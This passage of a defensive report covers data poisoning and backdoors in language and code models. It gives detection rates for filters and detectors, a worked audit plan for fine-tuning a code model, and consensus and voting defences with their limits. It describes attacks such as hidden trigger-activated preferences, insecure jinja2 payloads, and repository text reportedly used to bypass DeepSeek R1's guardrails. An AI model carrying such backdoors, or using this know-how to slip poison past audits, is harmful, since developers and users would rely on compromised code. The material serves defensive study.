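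|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger word | Uninformed | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that teach a model to act like Hitler | Informed | 100% | 100% |
| A dataset about Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer | Uninformed | 4.1% to 5.1% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer | Informed | 4.3% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 5.8% |

The uninformed filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they were hardly better than deleting samples at random, and the language model was worse. This may be partly because the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, cleaned up the poisoned data and then looked for poison in it. A different model might have found more. But a real attacker could take the same precaution with any public model, much as CodeBreaker tested its payloads against scanners.

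Rewriting the data didn't remove the poison either. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time after another model had paraphrased every answer, compared with 80% after the researchers deleted a random tenth of the data. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also failed to stop the attack on a smaller version of GPT-4.1.

Even a detector trained on samples of the actual poison was only about 30% accurate at sorting samples into five groups, compared with 20% for random guessing. The groups were clean samples and one for each of the four targets. Removing the samples the detector flagged stopped the attack for only one target.

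A detector can also fail on unfamiliar clean data. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, which compares a fine-tuned model's parameters with those of its base model to find the main directions in which they changed. It then measures how strongly normal inputs activate those directions and flags any input outside the normal range. The method caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the clean customer requests and all the clean web tasks. The team had set the normal range using other data, as a real organisation might have to. The range was wrong for the web tasks even though the data used to set it came from the same simulated websites.

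In one case, questioning the trained model worked better than filtering its data. Draganov and colleagues took a model with a hidden fondness for Reagan, asked it questions such as what its favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 found something wrong in every test of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. This method was much less effective on a model whose hidden preference appeared only after a trigger.

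## How should an organisation combine the checks?

Data filters and model tests miss different kinds of poison, so an organisation needs both. The order of checks and data preparation also matters, because some ordinary preparation steps destroy evidence that later checks need.

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune an open code model for its own developers. It has 100,000 samples: 40,000 files from its own repositories, 50,000 from a public dataset and 10,000 that another model wrote. Its audit could have eight steps.

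| Step | What the company does | What it records | What stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Pins every version and computes digests of the files as they arrived | A manifest and each sample's origin | A digest that doesn't match, or a file of unknown origin |
| 2. Ranking | Sorts sources by how easily an outsider could have added a sample | Each source's rank and the reason for it | A source that no employee will take responsibility for |
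| 3. Scanning | Runs code scanners, duplicate detection and a reviewing model on whole files | Every finding, with the versions of tools and rules | Several flagged files that share an account, a comment or most of their text |
| 4. Statistical tests | Looks for tokens and lines that make code harder to predict | Settings, reference code and suspicious tokens | A rare token that recurs beside the same unsafe call |
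| 5. Training | Tests the base model, then trains it on the approved samples | Digests of the manifest, base model and scripts, with all settings | A manifest that differs from the approved one, or a suspicious base model |
| 6. Model tests | Compares the fine-tuned model with the base model on security tasks | Prompts, completions and the weaknesses covered | An insecure answer that has become much more common since fine-tuning |
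| 7. Release | Signs the model and keeps the previous version ready | The model's digest, open findings and who accepted them | A serious finding that nobody can explain |
| 8. Reports | Collects bad suggestions from developers | The prompt, completion, settings and model version | A bad suggestion that the company can reproduce |

Before it sees any findings, the organisation should agree on which results would stop the release. An unwelcome result is easy to explain away when the release date is close.

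The organisation should scan the data before removing duplicates and comments, because duplicates and comments can reveal an attack. It should take the reference code for the statistical tests from files its own developers have reviewed, not from the public dataset. Tests that need a trained model's representations have to wait for a trial training run.

A single flagged file shouldn't stop the run. If the scanner flags 5% of 100,000 samples, as Semgrep did in the largest test by Improta and colleagues, the organisation will have 5,000 flagged samples, most of them probably careless rather than malicious. It can set these aside and continue, as in the promotion gate that Tan and colleagues propose. They also recommend tight limits on network access and permissions.

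### Ranking sources by trust

A useful ranking depends on who could have added a sample and whether the organisation could find that person's other samples. A repository's popularity is a poor guide because people can buy GitHub stars.

The company's own repositories would normally rank highest, since the company knows who changed each file and when. But they may contain code that employees copied from the internet or accepted from a coding assistant. If the company can identify the original source of those files, it should rank them by that source.

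Each repository in the public dataset needs its own rank. Reviewed projects with a long, independently archived history should rank above new ones from unknown accounts. The 10,000 model-written samples count as a single source because a fault in that model could affect all of them.

Public repositories deserve caution even without a confirmed case of planted insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in GitHub repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. If this account is right, it contradicts Semgrep's statement that no such case was publicly known.

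A source's rank determines what happens to its flagged files. The company might have a person review flagged files from its own repositories but exclude all those that come from low-ranked sources. It should scan every source, because an attacker can take over a trusted account.

### Comparing models before release

The company has the base model, so it can look for changes that fine-tuning caused. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a way to do this for triggerless poisoning when the auditor doesn't know which task the attacker chose.

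The method compares the fine-tuned model with its base model on a list of tasks (141 in the tests). It keeps the three tasks on which the models' next-token predictions differ most. It then samples responses from both models and looks for wording that the fine-tuned model repeats and the base model never uses. If such wording appears in at least 60% of the responses to a task, the method reports the fine-tuned model as poisoned.

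The researchers tested the method on 216 models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean samples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The tasks involved ordinary writing, such as verse and dialogue, so a company would have to adapt the method for code, where file and variable names change from one completion to the next. The 60% threshold may also be too high, since the plain Flask payload in the 2024 attack study appeared in only 38.5% of completions. The method also can't identify a task that isn't on the list.

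The company can run a second comparison to find which source caused a change. It trains one model on all 100,000 samples and another without the public dataset. If only the first model writes the jinja2 call for ordinary Flask pages, the public dataset is the likely source. The company can then leave out different groups of repositories to narrow the search, although this works less well if the attacker spread the poison across many groups.

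After release, each confirmed report should lead to a new scanner rule and another scan of the stored data. Wang and colleagues propose a cycle like this for data scans, model tests and tracing, but haven't tested it.

### Testing the audit with planted samples

Published detection rates may not apply to the company's own data, so the company should measure its audit's detection rate directly. It can copy the corpus to an isolated system, plant harmless test samples there, run the checks and count how many of the planted samples they miss.

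The planted files could contain a call to a made-up function that does nothing, with some of the traces that known attacks leave, such as a repeated comment or a group of near-copies. Someone outside the audit team should keep a private list of the planted files' digests, and the files should carry no label that a check could recognise. Afterwards, the company deletes the copy and compares the list with the real manifest to make sure no planted file reached the training data.

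A made-up function won't match any existing scanner rule. The company can add a temporary rule for it to test whether the scanner reads every file. To test the existing rules, the company needs real insecure code with hand-checked labels. This code is safe in the isolated copy as long as nobody runs it or uses it to train a model for release.

Planted samples also have to resemble normal code. In the *Winter Soldier* study (2025), researchers planted harmless samples to find out whether a model had trained on their data. They didn't try to disguise the samples, and they report that an ordinary quality filter rated all of them as low quality. A company that planted such obvious samples could detect all of them without learning whether its checks would catch a careful attack.

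Suppose the company plants 200 samples and the checks find 150. The measured recall is 75%, but the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 80%. Even if the checks found all of 60 planted samples, the true miss rate for samples of that kind could still be almost 5%.

The organisation should record which checks found each poisoned sample, because the benefit of combining checks depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose two checks each find 60% of 200 poisoned samples. If their failures are unrelated, about 32 samples will get past both. If they miss the same samples, 80 will get past both, and the second check adds nothing.

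Tan and colleagues also plan to count false alarms on a set of clean files and track how often staff make exceptions to the gate's rules. Frequent exceptions would suggest that the rules are too strict to follow.

Checks can perform poorly when tested on known poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on text data. The researchers set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the samples, the original share of poison. Most of the combinations tested found no poisoned samples, and the best, with an F1 score of 0.378, missed most of them.

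The company should test more than the scanners. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends examining how an organisation collects and stores its data, who has access to it, and how well it tracks the data's origin. For example, the company could alter a file after download and see whether anyone notices that its digest has changed. It could also train a throwaway model on the planted copy and see whether the model checks reveal the made-up function.

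These results apply only to the kinds of samples the company planted. In the comparison by Draganov and colleagues, filters found every sample with a fixed trigger word but hardly any of the model-written poison. An audit team will also tend to plant what its tools were built to find. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which private security firms try to poison frontier models. A smaller company could hire an outside team to choose the planted samples, although a real attacker might use a kind that team didn't think of.

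### What developers of code models report

BigCode and IBM have published some of their data-cleaning steps, such as removing malware and masking keys. These steps are worth copying, but they don't target insecure code, and a list of filters doesn't show how many planted samples would get through.

Banerjee and Aarne call data auditing "significantly underdeveloped" and doubt that market incentives alone will change this. Their judgement covers the whole field, so it doesn't establish what any particular company does in private. A customer who wants to know should ask the supplier for results from a test with planted poisoned samples and a description of those samples.

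### Data that nobody can vet

Even after these checks, the company can't be sure that the 50,000 public samples are clean. Leaving them out is the only sure way to remove any poison they contain. The comparison model trained without them would show how much useful ability the company would lose. If the loss is small, there is little reason to take the risk. However, the base model may already have learned from the same repositories, and leaving out the samples wouldn't undo that.

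Capping each source's contribution is less drastic, but the cap has to be very low. A limit of 1% would allow 1,000 samples from one repository, but Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 for one of their attacks. With a limit of 25 samples, the company would need at least 2,000 repositories to fill the public half of its corpus, and an attacker with four repositories could still contribute 100 samples. The company should therefore apply the cap to groups of related accounts.

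Caps look more promising for code that another model wrote. Draganov and colleagues tested a poison whose effect depended on its share of the data, so limiting each generating model to a small share should weaken that kind of attack, although they didn't test on code.

The company could also hold back new data for several months and then check whether the repository it came from still exists. This should help against short-lived attacks, like most of the fake-star campaigns that He and colleagues found. Waiting would also give volunteers time to reverse a malicious edit. It wouldn't help against a patient attacker whose insecure code looks like an ordinary mistake, because nobody would have a reason to report the code.

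### Training a separate model on each source

The company could also train one model on each source and keep only what the models agree on. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. The company would fine-tune a copy of the base model on each source, use all the copies together to write new answers to the training prompts, and train a fresh model on those answers.

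One of its rules compares each copy with the base model at every token. A token's probability changes only if all the copies move it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes. Suppose the base model gives the jinja2 call a probability of 0.05. The copy trained on the public dataset gives it 0.70, while the other two give it 0.05 and 0.04. Not all the copies raise the probability, so the method keeps the base model's 0.05, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

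In one test, the researchers trained four copies of a model to classify users' requests, and also trained three of them on bad medical advice. When all four copies had to agree, the final model kept the useful skill and at most 5% of its medical answers were bad. Requiring only three to agree let the bad advice through in 36 of 80 answers.

The strict rule would cause a problem for the company in this example, because its own repositories are the only source that teaches its in-house libraries. Requiring agreement would discard the knowledge it wants the model to learn. Narang and colleagues found the same problem in a simpler test. When one of four sources lacked a useful habit, the habit disappeared under one of the strict rules, and requiring three copies to agree restored it in 104 of 128 responses. But the company has only three sources, and only one contains the in-house code.

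Agreement between the sources is also weak evidence if they aren't independent. An attacker might contribute to several of them, or the model that wrote the 10,000 samples might have trained on the public dataset. The researchers didn't test the method on code.

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison that needs fewer resources and runs while developers use the model. It compares the model's output with that of a reference model trained on other data. If the main model gives a token at least 20 times the probability that the reference model does, the reference model replaces the token. This reduced the success rate of a code-injection backdoor from 45% to zero. Across the five attacks tested, output took about 1.3 times as long on average.

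A plausible payload could still get past CleanGen. In the jinja2 example, the model's probability of 0.70 is only 14 times the reference model's 0.05, so CleanGen would not replace the call. It might also replace the names of in-house functions, because a reference model that hasn't seen them would give them very low probabilities.

Other researchers compare whole answers. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method in which one of several models proposes an answer, and the system is more likely to accept it if the other models also assign it a high probability. After a set number of rejections, the system gives no answer. When Narang and colleagues tried this on their own poisoned models, the system refused every request in one test. It might also refuse many coding requests, since programmers can write the same function in many ways.

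### Guarantees from a vote

None of these comparisons guarantees that a given number of poisoned samples will fail. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence that does, originally for image classifiers. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. It assigns each sample to a part using a number computed from that sample alone, so adding a poisoned sample changes only one part and at most one vote.

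Changing a vote can reduce the winner's total by one and increase a rival's by one. With *V*₁ votes for the winner and *V*₂ for the runner-up, the result is therefore safe against *k* added or removed samples if

*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1

If 15 of 20 models vote for one answer and 4 for another, the difference is 11 and *k* is 5. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another. For at least half of the test images, the defence could guarantee the result against more than 500 images added to a set of handwritten digits, but only nine added to a harder set of photographs.

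The guarantee requires many models, each trained on little data, at the attack sizes that matter here. To withstand 90 poisoned samples, the company would need at least 181 models that all agreed, each trained on about 550 samples. For 250 poisoned samples, it would need 501 models, each trained on about 200 samples.

The amount of data limits how many parts the company can divide it into. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) suggests estimating the maximum number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of samples one model needs. If a model needed 5,000 samples to learn the company's conventions, the corpus would support 20 models. Even if all 20 agreed, they could withstand only nine poisoned samples.

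The company could get more protection from 20 models by assigning whole repositories to parts. By the same argument, it would then be protected against nine poisoned repositories, however many files each contained, as long as each repository's assignment depended only on its name.

Text is harder to protect than a single label because each token depends on those before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the vote to text and tested it on an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 samples among 500 small models. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 samples to make the agent choose a different tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. Running all 500 in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per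 answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

The guarantees were much shorter for free text. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, the best voting method protected an average of about eight tokens against one changed sample, and about one token against nine changed samples. The unsafe ending of the Flask page is far longer than eight tokens.

Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many samples an attacker would need to make the model produce one particular harmful sequence. This guarantee holds for more tokens, but ruling out one wording of the jinja2 call doesn't rule out equivalent ones. A guarantee for an ordinary prompt also doesn't cover the same prompt with a trigger added. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) lists backdoors among the attacks that partition-based guarantees can't address.

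Voting may still help where the guarantee doesn't apply. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, attacks succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but at most 5.73% of the time against 20 models voting together.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these guarantees on code generation. The company could start by having a few models, each trained on different repositories, complete the same security-sensitive functions. If one model repeatedly generated an unsafe call that the others didn't, the company would inspect that model's repositories first.
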